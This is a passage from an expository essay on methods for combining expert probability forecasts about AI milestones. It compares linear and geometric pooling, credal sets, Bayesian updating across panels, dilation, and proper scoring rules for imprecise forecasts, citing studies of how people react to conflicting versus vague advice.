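Adding a measure of spread fixes much of this with one extra number. The standard deviation of the forecasts is zero on the unanimous panel, 45 percentage points on the split panel and 27 on the lone-dissenter panel. A reader who sees "average 50%, standard deviation 45 points" knows that the panel isn't unanimous, but can't work out the individual forecasts. Four people at 0%, two at 50% and four at 100% have the same average as the split panel and, to the nearest point, the same standard deviation.

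The envelope distinguishes the unanimous panel from the split one, but it gives the same range, 5% to 95%, for the split panel, the panel with a lone dissenter and the vague panel. Each of these three needs a different next step. The two halves of the split panel could discuss what they disagree about. Somebody should ask the lone dissenter what they know, but trimming would hide the dissenter altogether. Discussion won't help the vague panel much, because its members already agree that they don't know.

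A credal set containing only the experts' forecasts does slightly better, because it shows that nobody on the split panel holds a middling view. Its convex closure hides this by adding every weighted average of 5% and 95%, which makes the split panel look like the vague one. Elkin and Pettigrew warn that lower and upper probabilities alone leave out part of a group's opinion, and suggest keeping the set as well. But a set doesn't record how many people hold each view, so the split and lone-dissenter panels have identical sets.

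Only the full list of answers distinguishes all four panels. When a survey has too many answers to print, a count of those in each probability band works nearly as well for a single question. It works less well across several questions, because separate counts don't show whether the same people gave the high answers each time.

The vague panel needs an extra rule because an analyst can't average ranges until something turns each one into a number. The obvious choice is the midpoint, which makes the vague panel another 50%. But Smithson (2015), in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*, points out that the best estimate depends on how the range came about. Suppose an expert started with one probability and mixed in some total doubt, as in a contamination set. The starting probability is then

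lower bound / (1 − upper bound + lower bound)

For a range of 5% to 95%, this also gives 50%, because the range is symmetrical around 50%. For a range of 10% to 80%, it gives 33%, while the midpoint is 45%.

Most people seem to use something close to the midpoint of a range. Smithson reanalysed a study in 24 countries in which members of the public read sentences from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report that contained words such as "likely". Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the authors meant. The midpoint of a participant's range was within five percentage points of their best estimate about 75% of the time, compared with 49% for the contamination formula. Participants were interpreting words rather than a panel's bounds, but the result suggests that many people who read "5% to 95%" will think "50%".

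### Judgements that every expert shares

One way to choose a pooling rule is to set requirements, which philosophers call axioms, for what it should never do to a panel's opinions. Two axioms that Elkin and Pettigrew discuss bear directly on faithfulness, because they require the rule to preserve things the experts agree on.

The unanimity axiom has a strong and a weak form. The strong form requires that if every expert gives an event the same probability, the pool gives it that probability too, whatever else they disagree about. The weak form applies only when the experts agree about everything. The linear pool satisfies both forms. Geometric pooling satisfies only the weak form, so two people who both gave a 50% chance of no rain could end up with a pooled chance above 51%.

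Multiplying the experts' odds without taking a root can produce a probability far more extreme than any of them gave. If all ten members of a panel say 60%, each gives odds of 1.5. Multiplying these gives 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is a probability of 98%. An outsider who thinks the ten had separate evidence might reasonably believe 98%, but it is plainly wrong as a summary of what the ten people think.

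A unanimous panel can still be wrong in a way its members could have discovered by talking. Suppose the question is whether exactly one company will reach some capability this year. One expert has learned in confidence that a certain company will, and another has learned the same about a rival. Each thinks "exactly one" is very likely, but their combined evidence shows that it is false. Elkin and Pettigrew accept that a group may need to relax the axiom when members have private evidence like this. A faithful report would still show that both experts thought the event likely.

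The other axiom requires that events which every expert treats as independent, or unrelated, stay independent after pooling.

The linear pool violates it, as the example of the technical breakthrough and the treaty showed. The effect is even larger on the split panel. Suppose its five sceptics give each of two unrelated capabilities 5%, and its five optimists give each 95%:

sceptic's chance of both: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

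optimist's chance of both: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

linear pool: (0.25% + 90.25%) / 2 = 45.25%

The pool gives each capability a 50% chance, but news that the first has arrived raises the pooled chance of the second to 90.5%, although every member of the panel would call the news irrelevant. The pooled chance of both is therefore about 45%, rather than the 25% it would be if the capabilities were independent. On the lone-dissenter panel, the same news would raise the pooled chance of the second from 14% to 66%.

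A short formula shows when this happens. Let p₁ and p₂ be two experts' probabilities for the first event, q₁ and q₂ their probabilities for the second, and w the weight on the first expert. If both experts treat the events as independent, then

pooled chance of both − product of the pooled chances = w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

Elkin and Pettigrew report a theorem that the difference is zero only if one expert has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events. The difference can also be negative. Suppose five members give 95% to the first capability and 5% to the second, and the other five do the reverse. Each capability still has five people on each side and a pooled chance of 50%, but the pooled chance of both is 4.75%. Separate counts for the two questions would be the same for this panel as for the one that gives 45.25%.

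Geometric pooling does give 25% for the sceptics and optimists if the analyst pools the four possible combinations of the two events. If the analyst divides the outcomes more finely, it can also break independence, and no version is guaranteed to preserve independence unless one expert has all the weight.

Whether the new connection is a fault depends on the purpose. An outsider who doesn't know which half of the panel understands AI should link the two capabilities, as the second-order distribution did for Panel A. But as a summary of the panel's views, the pooled distribution is wrong, because all ten members reject the connection. Some philosophers have argued that such connections are harmless because nobody is likely to take much interest in them. Elkin and Pettigrew disagree, and AI forecasts seem to support their view, because people often want to know how likely several milestones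 are together.

An analyst could restore independence by publishing 50% for each capability and 25% for both. But then every member of the split panel would expect 43% for each and 39% for both to have a lower squared error. Elkin and Pettigrew report another theorem showing that every summary other than a linear pool has an alternative that all the experts expect to be more accurate, and that no linear pool does. So when the experts disagree about both events, a single distribution must break their shared judgement of independence, be one that they all expect the same alternative to beat, or adopt one side's forecast.

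The set of bare forecasts avoids this choice, and Elkin and Pettigrew say it satisfies every axiom on their list. But none of those axioms concerns how many people hold each view, so a rule can satisfy them all and still give the same result for the split panel and the lone-dissenter panel.

### Disagreement that is only noise

Preserving every difference between forecasters isn't always right either. Imagine ten teams forecasting hospital admissions during an epidemic. They all use the same assumptions, but each fits its model to a different, incomplete set of case reports. Their errors will partly cancel out. If each team's error has standard deviation σ and the errors are independent, then

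standard deviation of the average's error = σ / √n

With ten teams and a σ of 40 admissions, this is about 13. A combined forecast wide enough to cover all ten answers would overstate the teams' uncertainty.

Now suppose five teams assume people will stay at home as cases rise, and the other five assume they won't. Adding more teams to each side won't cancel that difference. One assumption will turn out closer to the truth, and the combined forecast should be wide enough to include the outcomes predicted under both.

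Quantile averaging is the better way to pool timelines that differ because of noise, while the linear pool is better for timelines that differ because the experts hold rival assumptions. The linear pool's distribution widens as the experts' forecasts move apart.

When a panel's spread reflects both real disagreement and random error, an analyst can estimate the error by asking the same experts the question again some weeks later. Suppose the experts' central dates have a standard deviation of 10 years, and the repeated answers show a random error of about 6 years in each. If the error is unrelated to the expert's underlying view, the variances add, so the real disagreement has a variance of 100 − 36 = 64, or a standard deviation of 8 years. This method detects only errors that change between the two rounds. Someone who misread the question the first time will probably misread it again, and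 an error that all the experts share won't show up.

Random error is a poor explanation for the split panel, because ten people estimating the same number would hardly ever form two tight groups at opposite ends of the scale by chance. The lone dissenter is harder to judge. That person may know something the others don't, or may have given the probability that the event *won't* happen by mistake, in which case they agree with everyone else. Asking the forecaster could resolve this, which no pooling formula can do.

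### How people react to ranges and to conflicts

Confusing a split panel with a vague one would matter less if people treated the two the same way. Psychologists have tested whether they do by comparing how people respond to sources that conflict and to sources that agree but are vague.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies of people's reactions to two equally believable sources. The sources either gave conflicting messages or agreed on an ambiguous message with equivalent information. People generally preferred the ambiguous agreement and found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people doubt whether the sources are trustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can accept a vague agreement and only have to live with the uncertainty.

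People's preference for vague agreement over conflict depended on the outcome. They clearly avoided conflict when the outcome was good, but divided almost evenly when it was bad. When a bad outcome was highly probable, they even preferred conflict, perhaps because one of the two sources then offered some hope. Their judgements of credibility didn't change in this way. Severe harm from AI is a bad outcome, so the general preference for vague agreement may not apply to forecasts of it.

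Smithson's 2015 article also describes an online study with 395 usable responses from North American adults. About 84% said that two different exact estimates conflicted more than two identical ranges, so most people notice the difference between a split panel and a vague one when they can see both. Participants also noticed differences that an envelope removes. For example, the ranges 20–80% and 40–60% have the same envelope as the ranges 20–60% and 40–80%, and in both pairs the lower ends are 20 points apart, as are the upper ends. When given two pairs of this kind, 61.5% of participants saw more conflict in the pair where one range lay inside the other. They may have counted the difference in vagueness as a further disagreement.

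Noticing a difference doesn't have to change what anyone does. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, studied 80 people who worked for insurers in the United States, nearly two-thirds of them actuaries. The participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms gave them the probability of damage in one of three forms:

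- exact agreement, where both firms said 1%
- a shared range, where both firms said 0.5% to 2%
- conflict, where one firm said 0.5% and the other said 2%

Each participant saw three scenarios, each with a different hazard and a different form of advice, and named the lowest premium they would charge before administrative and other costs.

For a one-year contract, average premiums were 25% higher with the range than with exact agreement, and 30% higher with the conflict. Some of this increase may come from insurers averaging the two figures. The ordinary average of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who used it would charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, and the insurers still charged more when they had no agreed figure. But the expected loss subtracted for the range and the conflict was $1,125, although 1.25% of $100,000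 is $1,250.

The range and the conflict have the same average, so that problem doesn't affect the comparison between them. Across all three hazards, one-year premiums were 4.5% higher for the conflict than for the range, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Conflict raised premiums by 8.5% for floods and 13.9% for hurricanes, neither significantly. For fire, it lowered one-year premiums by 8.3%, which was just significant, and 20-year premiums by 29.4%. With only about 27 answers per scenario, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

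The insurers did judge the firms differently. In the fire scenario, 58% agreed that both firms had done their work very well when the firms gave the same exact figure, compared with 20% when the firms conflicted. The differences for flood and hurricane were not significant. The insurers were more likely to say that the task itself was very difficult when the firms gave the same range than when they gave the same exact figure.

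*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* may explain why people avoided conflict in the 1999 studies while the insurers' prices barely reflected it. Its participants chose between a low certain payment and a higher uncertain one, and it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from a range or from a conflict. But they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict when they chose directly between a range and an equivalent conflict. The insurers never saw both for the same hazard, so they too had to judge each one on its own.

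None of these experiments used AI forecasts or panels of ten, but a government that receives a single report is in much the same position as the insurers. It would probably react to a split panel about as it would to a vague one, so it might not notice if a report presented a split panel as a vague one. The experiments also suggest a motive for presenting it that way. Conflicting forecasts can make experts look incompetent, whereas a wide range they all agree on makes the question look hard. The members of a split panel might well keep more of the public's trust by signing a joint statement that said "5% to 95%", even though each of them is nearly certain of the answer.

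## How each method responds to new evidence

When something relevant happens, such as an AI system passing a test it used to fail, forecasters revise their probabilities. An analyst who has combined those probabilities into a single probability or a range then has to revise the result. The methods can produce very different results even when everyone agrees on what the news means.

### Updating Panel A

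The standard way to revise a probability is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose Panel A sees a test result, and all three members think it had an 80% chance of appearing if the event will happen by 2035 and a 20% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so we multiply each member's odds by 4. Their odds of 1/9, 3/7 and 4 become 4/9, 12/7 and 16, and their probabilities rise from 10%, 30% and 80% to about 31%, 63% and 94%.

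The average of the new forecasts is about 63%. But an analyst who had already pooled the old forecasts at 40% would multiply odds of 2/3 by 4 and get 8/3, or about 73%.

| Method | Before the evidence | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 40% | 73% | 63% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 36.5% | 70% | 70% |
| Median | 30% | 63% | 63% |
| Envelope | 10% to 80% | 31% to 94% | 31% to 94% |

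The geometric mean of odds gives the same answer whether we update before or after combining the forecasts, because multiplying all three odds by 4 also multiplies their geometric mean by 4. The median does too, because the update leaves the forecasters in the same order.

The envelope shrinks from 70 points to 63 only because all the forecasts move towards 100%. The highest odds are still 36 times the lowest, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. Three more such results would move the envelope to about 97% to 99.9%. An envelope near zero can widen before it narrows. For example, an envelope of 1% to 10% would become about 4% to 31% after one such result.

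### Whether the order should matter

A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether the group pools or updates first. Madansky proposed this condition in a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, so that the group's decisions would look to an outsider like those of one Bayesian. If F is the pooling rule, pᵢ is expert i's distribution and a raised L means "updated on the evidence", the condition is

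F(p₁ᴸ, p₂ᴸ, …, pₙᴸ) = F(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)ᴸ

Stewart and Ojea Quintana stress that it applies only when the experts agree on how likely the evidence is under each outcome.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, defend the condition because without it, people can manipulate the result by choosing when to release information. A company that wanted a high linear pool from Panel A could hold back its test result until the panel had pooled. Elkin and Pettigrew give the example of a company's board that is liable for an injury if its collective probability of causing one was above a threshold. With a threshold of 70% and Panel A's numbers, whether the board is liable would depend on whether it pooled or updated first.

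Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, extend a standard betting argument about individuals to conclude that groups should also update by Bayes' rule. Suppose Panel A bets according to its linear pool. Before the test, it would pay 72 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, with a refund if the test result doesn't appear. If the result appears and the members average their new forecasts, they would sell the ticket for 63 cents and lose 9 cents. An opponent could add a small side bet on the test so that the panel loses whether or not the result appears.

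This argument doesn't rule out the linear pool, because the panel could avoid the loss by keeping its 73%. Elkin and Pettigrew cite a theorem by Howard Raiffa that explains where that figure comes from. Updating a linear pool is the same as updating each expert and then changing the weights:

new weight of expert i ∝ old weight × probability that expert i gave to the evidence

Panel A's members gave probabilities of 26%, 38% and 68% to the test result. Their weights therefore change from one third each to about 20%, 29% and 52%, and the weighted average of their new forecasts is 73%.

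Elkin and Pettigrew think this change of weights is often sensible. They imagine two equally expert racegoers, one who thought a horse had probably won yesterday and one who thought it had probably lost. When they learn that it won, the first has the better record and arguably deserves more weight.

That seems right for Panel A if the 40% came from giving each forecaster an equal chance of being right. In that case, the mistake is to weight the new forecasts equally, as a repeated survey does when it takes a simple average of the new answers. Correcting the weights requires knowing how probable each forecaster had thought the news was, which surveys rarely collect.

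The order also matters less when forecasters have seen different evidence. Suppose each member of Panel A had privately seen a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The combined ratio would be 4³ = 64, which would raise the geometric pool from 36.5% to about 97%. Pooling their updated forecasts would give only 70%. Dietrich and List therefore defend external Bayesianity only for experts who share their information.

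### What no single pool can do

Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, attributes a well-known impossibility theorem to Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*. In his summary, any pooled probability must either fail to respect unanimous beliefs or fail to follow Bayesian updating. That is too brief to be true, because geometric pooling does both. The result needs a further condition, and it applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes. No pooling rule can then meet all of these requirements:

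- It produces one probability distribution from any set of experts' distributions.
- If all the experts have the same distribution, it returns that distribution.
- Its probability for each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- It is externally Bayesian.
- It doesn't always adopt the same expert's opinion.

The proof first establishes that only linear pools satisfy the requirements about unanimity and separate events. It then uses Madansky's result that a linear pool is externally Bayesian in every case only if one expert has all the weight. With two experts, the order of pooling and updating makes no difference in the special cases where they agree on how likely the evidence was, or on how likely the event is given the evidence.

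In his 1983 thesis, *Towards a consensus of opinion*, Genest reached a similar impossibility result for continuous quantities such as dates. He assumed that the pooled density at each point depends continuously on the experts' densities at that point and is zero where all of theirs are zero.

Panel A's question has only two outcomes, so the theorem does not apply to the geometric mean of odds or the median there. A timeline divided into "before 2035", "2035 to 2050" and "later or never" has three outcomes. Geometric pooling can still be externally Bayesian if the analyst pools the probability of each period and rescales the results to add up to 100%. But the pooled chance of "before 2035" then also depends on how each expert splits the remaining probability between the later periods. Pooling the odds on a CDF year by year is not externally Bayesian, because experts who agree on how likely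 the evidence would be if the event happened in each period can still disagree on how likely it would be if the event happened by 2050.

A credal set escapes in another way, by not producing a single distribution.

### When forecasts come together

Repeated trials can bring forecasters together in a way that the single test result didn't. Suppose two people disagree about how often an AI system will succeed at a certain kind of task. A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior for such a rate. Its mean is a / (a + b), and it behaves roughly like a record of a earlier successes and b earlier failures. After k successes in n trials, it becomes

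Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

One person starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%, and the other with Beta(8, 2), which has a mean of 80%. After 20 successes in 40 trials, they have Beta(21, 29) and Beta(28, 22), with means of 42% and 56%. The gap has fallen from 70 percentage points to 14. In this example, the gap after n trials is 7 / (10 + n) whatever the results, so after 400 trials it would be under 2 points.

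They converge because they agree on how to interpret each trial, neither has ruled out the true rate, and their priors aren't very firm. If their priors were Beta(100, 900) and Beta(800, 200), which have the same means but a hundred times the weight, their estimates would still be about 67 percentage points apart after the 40 trials.

### An event that happens only once

Forecasters of AI timelines have no such repeated trials, so they have to use indirect evidence, such as test scores and company revenues. They often disagree about what this evidence implies, as the LEAP panelists did.

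If Panel A's members, at 10%, 30% and 80%, give the same news likelihood ratios of 1, 2 and 4 respectively, their forecasts become 10%, 46% and 94%, and the range widens from 70 points to 84. The condition of external Bayesianity doesn't apply here because the members disagree about the likelihood ratio, and an analyst who has only the pooled 40% has no agreed ratio to use. An analyst who pools with the geometric mean of odds can still update the group's forecast if each member reports a ratio, by multiplying the group's odds by the geometric mean of the three ratios, which is 2.

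The passing of time does give timeline forecasters some evidence they can agree on. If AI hasn't reached the capability by 2034, every earlier date is wrong. On Panel B, the forecaster centred on 2030 gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would take longer than that, while the one centred on 2050 was almost certain it would. Updating the linear pool therefore cuts the 2030 forecaster's weight from 50% to about 2%.

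The other methods respond much less. If the 2030 forecaster only removes the dates that have passed, the remaining probability gives a 94% chance of arrival by 2036. Averaging the two updated forecasts equally gives 47%, and the envelope runs from almost 0% to 94%. The updated linear pool gives about 2%. A real forecaster would probably rethink the whole forecast by then, but Bayes' rule alone doesn't require it.

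Updating every distribution in a set separately has a serious weakness, because a distribution stays in the set however badly it predicted the evidence, unless it assigned that evidence zero probability. An analyst could drop the worst predictors, but would then have to choose a cutoff.

### When news widens a range

Dilation can happen even when everyone agrees on how to interpret the news. Imagine someone tosses a fair coin and a mystery coin whose chance of heads, m, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The tosses don't affect each other, so the chance that the fair coin landed heads is 50%. Then a witness says that the two coins landed the same way. The chance that the fair coin landed heads is now

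0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5(1 − m)) = m

Because m could be anything, the exact 50% has become a range of 0% to 100%. If the witness had said the coins landed on different sides, the answer would be 1 − m, which has the same range.

Critics find this absurd because the person knows in advance that either answer will turn a precise 50% into a range, and so would do better not to ask. Someone with a precise prior that spreads belief evenly over m would stay at 50%.

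Defenders reply that the evidence about the fair coin has become ambiguous. If the mystery coin nearly always lands heads, a match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads, and if it nearly always lands tails, a match is strong evidence of tails. A person who doesn't know the mystery coin's bias can't tell which result the match supports.

The defence is easier to accept when the evidence is an anonymous leak. Suppose a panel gives a 50% chance that a company has secretly built some AI system, and an informant says that it has. If the panel knows only that the informant is right somewhere between 30% and 90% of the time, whether or not the system exists, its range becomes 30% to 90%. A denial would have given 10% to 70%. The wider range reflects doubt about the informant, although a panel that knew nothing about the informant might reasonably ignore the leak and keep its 50%.

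### Starting from total ignorance

Some ranges are so wide that evidence can't narrow them. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, treats this as an advantage when discussing the Doomsday argument, which tries to predict how many humans will ever live. In Richard Gott's version, a person is the r-th human to be born out of an unknown total N, and is equally likely to have any place in the order. If the prior for N is proportional to 1/N, Bayes' rule gives

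P(N ≤ x, given r) = 1 − r/x

If 100 billion people have been born so far, the doomsday argument gives a 95% chance that the total number ever born will be at most 20 times that, or 2 trillion. Benétreau-Dupin objects that nobody should be able to learn this much from a lack of knowledge.

He replaces the single prior with an infinite set of priors that decline at different rates, some of them extremely slowly. He argues that their 95% limits have no upper bound, so the set gives no prediction. His example curves don't show this, because they are proportional to 1/N^γ with γ above 1, which gives a limit of r × 20^(1/γ), always below 20r. But his description of the set also allows flatter priors, which do support his conclusion. A prior spread almost evenly up to 1,000 times the present count gives a limit of about 700 times that count, and one spread up to a million times the count gives a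 limit of about 500,000 times.

The same breadth is a fault when the evidence is good. If a credal set contains every beta distribution, the range for the AI system's success rate is 0% to 100% both before and after the 40 trials, because some priors in the set are strong enough to outweigh any number of trials.

Benétreau-Dupin mentions excluding such dogmatic priors by setting a lower bound on the variance of every prior. For example, if every beta prior must have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, none can carry more weight than 24 trials. After 400 real trials, the range of means would then be at most 6 percentage points wide.

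He notes that this restriction doesn't affect his Doomsday result, where the trouble comes from priors that are too spread out. Making a prediction would require limiting how spread out the priors can be, and the prediction would depend on the limit chosen. Someone who claims total ignorance about when AI will reach a capability has the same problem. Unless they rule out priors that put nearly all the probability centuries away, they can't name a year by which AI is likely to reach it.

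A panel's range can also stay fixed if individual forecasters answer exactly 0% or 100%. No likelihood ratio can change those probabilities, so a range that includes both stays at 0% to 100% however much evidence arrives. Replacing 0% with 1% lets the lower bound move, but raising it to 50% would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99.

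## Scoring a number and scoring a range

When 2035 is over, everyone will know whether Panel A's event happened, and an analyst will be able to grade the three forecasts. The usual tool for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

score = (p − y)²

The score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

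A scoring rule is proper if people can expect their best score by stating what they really believe, and strictly proper if any other answer has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper. If someone believes the probability is p but says q, their expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Forecasters can't change the first part, and the second part is zero only when q equals p. Grading them on the plain difference instead of its square would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believes 30% would then expect a score of 0.42 for saying 30% and a lower, better score of 0.30 for saying 0%.

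### What averaging gains

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% (also the median) | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Average of the three scores | 0.447 | 0.247 |
| Linear pool, 40% | 0.360 | 0.160 |

The linear pool beats the average of the three scores by 0.087 in both columns. That is the variance of the three forecasts, and the same rule holds for any panel with equal weights:

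average of the members' scores = score of their average + variance of their forecasts

So whenever panel members disagree, their average forecast scores better than the expected score of a member picked at random. This isn't always true of the median forecast. If Panel A's event happens, the median scores 0.49, which is worse than the members' average score.

The identity compares the pool only with the members' average score, so the pool can still lose to most of the members. If the event doesn't happen, two of the three forecasters beat the pool. On a single question, the pool can never beat the best member, because at least one member is always as close to the outcome as the average is, or closer. Over several questions, the pool can beat every member if different members do well on different questions. Suppose one forecaster gives two events 90% and 50%, another gives them 50% and 90%,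 and both events happen. Each forecaster averages 0.13, while the pool's forecast is 70% both times and scores 0.09.

The pool's score also doesn't measure how far apart the members were. A panel at 39%, 40% and 41% would get the same 0.36 as Panel A if the event happened. Averaging would barely improve that panel's score, since its members would have scored about 0.36 anyway. It helps Panel A more only because its members' scores were worse on average.

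### Why a range is hard to grade

A range for a quantity is easy enough to score. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a company's revenue will be between $10 billion and $20 billion. A standard proper scoring rule adds the width of the interval to ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it, and lower scores are better. If revenue turns out to be $30 billion, the score is 10 + 10 × 10 = 110. An interval of $10 billion to $35 billion would have scored 25. Widening the interval makes a miss less likely but adds to the score, so the forecaster has a reason to make the interval as wide as their uncertainty warrants and no wider.

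We can observe whether an event happens but not its probability, so neither outcome can show that a range of "10% to 80%" was wrong. A range of 0% to 100% includes every possible probability, so a scoring rule that only penalized wrong ranges would give it a perfect score.

The obvious fixes don't work either. If an analyst scored the midpoint, "10% to 80%", "0% to 90%" and a plain "45%" would all get the same score, so the forecaster would have no reason to report the right width. Adding a penalty for width would give the plain "45%" the best score of the three. Scoring the end of the range furthest from the outcome would also push forecasters towards exact numbers.

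Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, adapted the Brier score to forecasts that give a lower and an upper probability. In the 2012 version, they proved that such forecasts have no strictly proper scoring rule, at least if the score is a single real number that changes continuously with the forecast.

Suppose an analyst uses the Brier score for exact forecasts and has to decide how to score the range "10% to 80%". For simplicity, assume the range gets the same score whether or not the event happens. An exact forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in both cases.

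- If the range scores more than 0.25, saying "50%" is better whatever happens, so nobody has a reason to state the range.
- If the range scores less than 0.25, people who believe exactly 50% do better by pretending to be unsure.
- If the range scores exactly 0.25, it ties with "50%", and honesty earns nothing.

Letting the range's score depend on the outcome doesn't help, because some other exact forecast then takes the place of 50%.

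This result is awkward for James Joyce, who used the example of the coin of unknown bias to argue that beliefs should sometimes be imprecise. He also holds that accuracy, or closeness to the truth, is what makes beliefs rational. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised version of the theorem to argue that he can't keep both views. If no measure of accuracy gives an honest range a better score than every alternative, accuracy can't be the reason for holding one.

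The philosopher Jason Konek has replied that the lack of a scoring rule like those for exact forecasts may be part of what imprecision is. This is a fair defence of holding a range, but it doesn't help someone who has collected ranges from twenty AI forecasters decide which of them to trust next time.

### Asking for every acceptable number

One way around the theorem is to keep the ordinary Brier score and consider how someone with a credal set would choose an exact forecast. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) examines which exact forecasts such a person would consider acceptable if they had to submit them for scoring.

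The answer depends on what "acceptable" means. Suppose the credal set contains only Panel A's three numbers. If a forecast is acceptable when it has the best expected score under at least one distribution in the set, the acceptable forecasts are 10%, 30% and 80%, and the analyst recovers the set exactly. If a forecast is acceptable unless some alternative has a better expected score under every distribution in the set, every forecast from 10% to 80% is acceptable, and the analyst can't tell that the set had gaps. Both results hold for any strictly proper score.

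A person who wants the best worst-case score reveals much less about their range. Under the Brier score they would say 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.25, and they would also say 50% if their range were 20% to 90%. Under another strictly proper score that Schervish and colleagues construct, the answer with the best worst case is about 58%, so the number reflects the scoring rule as much as the person's beliefs.

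This method recovers a set only from people who will list every acceptable forecast, because only one forecast is scored and the score doesn't reward them for listing the others.

Asking for Walley's buying and selling prices has a different weakness. Schervish and colleagues point out that naming such prices is unwise if the other side may already know the answer. Suppose a forecaster suspects that the other party works at an AI company and has seen unreleased results. The forecaster can be sure of not losing money only by offering to buy a $1 ticket for nothing and sell it for $1. The analyst then receives a range of 0% to 100%, even though the forecaster may have had a much narrower one in mind.

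### Drawing the weights at random

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, think earlier work failed because it left out the person who will use the forecast. They assume that a forecaster has a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and prefers one report to another only if the first does at least as well under every distribution in the set. Many reports then can't be compared. They show that, without further information, a scoring rule can be proper in this setting only if it gives every report the same score, which makes it useless.

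In the paper's solution, the decision maker first announces an aggregation rule, which turns the results under many distributions into one value, such as their average or the worst case. After receiving the forecaster's report, the decision maker uses the rule to choose an action, and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the action earns. The forecaster can now compare possible reports by applying the same rule to their own credal set.

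Under this scheme, forecasters never expect to lose by being honest, but they may not gain either. If the decision maker will use the midpoint, a forecaster whose range is 10% to 80% does just as well by reporting 45%. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem affects every announced rule that respects unanimity, meaning that it ranks one action above another whenever that action has higher expected utility under all the distributions.

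Their solution is to keep the exact rule secret. The decision maker announces only how likely each possible set of weights is, collects the report, and then draws the weights at random. Suppose the number to score will be

lower bound + λ × (upper bound − lower bound)

with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1 after the forecaster has reported. A forecaster whose real range is 10% to 80% might be scored on any number in between. If they report the true range, the number drawn always matches what the same weights give for their own beliefs. If they report "45%", it usually doesn't, and their expected Brier score is worse by about 0.04. Reporting the true bounds is the only way to avoid a loss of this kind, so the scheme is strictly proper.

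The scheme usefully rewards the correct width without requiring anyone to know the "true" probability, but it depends on forecasters judging each draw by the decision maker's weights. Someone who would settle on 45% for their own bets, whatever λ turned out to be, expects to score about 0.04 better by reporting "45%" instead of a range. The scheme therefore rewards a range only from people who have no settled way of choosing within it. Levi would probably say that only these people should give a range.

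The decision maker's best action also has to vary with the probability. A government choosing how much to spend on safety might spend slightly more at 41% than at 40%. A government that can only act or wait would do the same at both, so it would pay the same for both reports. Singh and colleagues treat sets with the same convex closure as equivalent, so the scheme doesn't distinguish a set of three forecasts from the whole range they span.

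### What exact numbers were worth to political forecasters

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story and then tests whether world politics is too complex for exact probabilities to mean anything, as people who defend such language often claim.

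Friedman and colleagues used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The volunteers gave percentages. The researchers rounded each percentage to the middle of a wider band, as if the volunteer had answered in words, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

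| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven bands, as official US guidance defines them | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three bands (low, medium and high) | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two bands (likely or unlikely) | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look very large partly because their original scores were so close to zero. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, about 7%, gives 0.005, which is nearly 13 times higher but still a very good score. The medians are smaller, and with three bands the superforecasters' median loss was 55%. For forecasts in the middle of the scale, rounding to seven bands worsened their scores by only about 2%.

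The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability bands, each roughly nine percentage points wide. Practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability were all associated with being able to use narrower bands, while education and numeracy made little difference after adjusting for forecasting skill.

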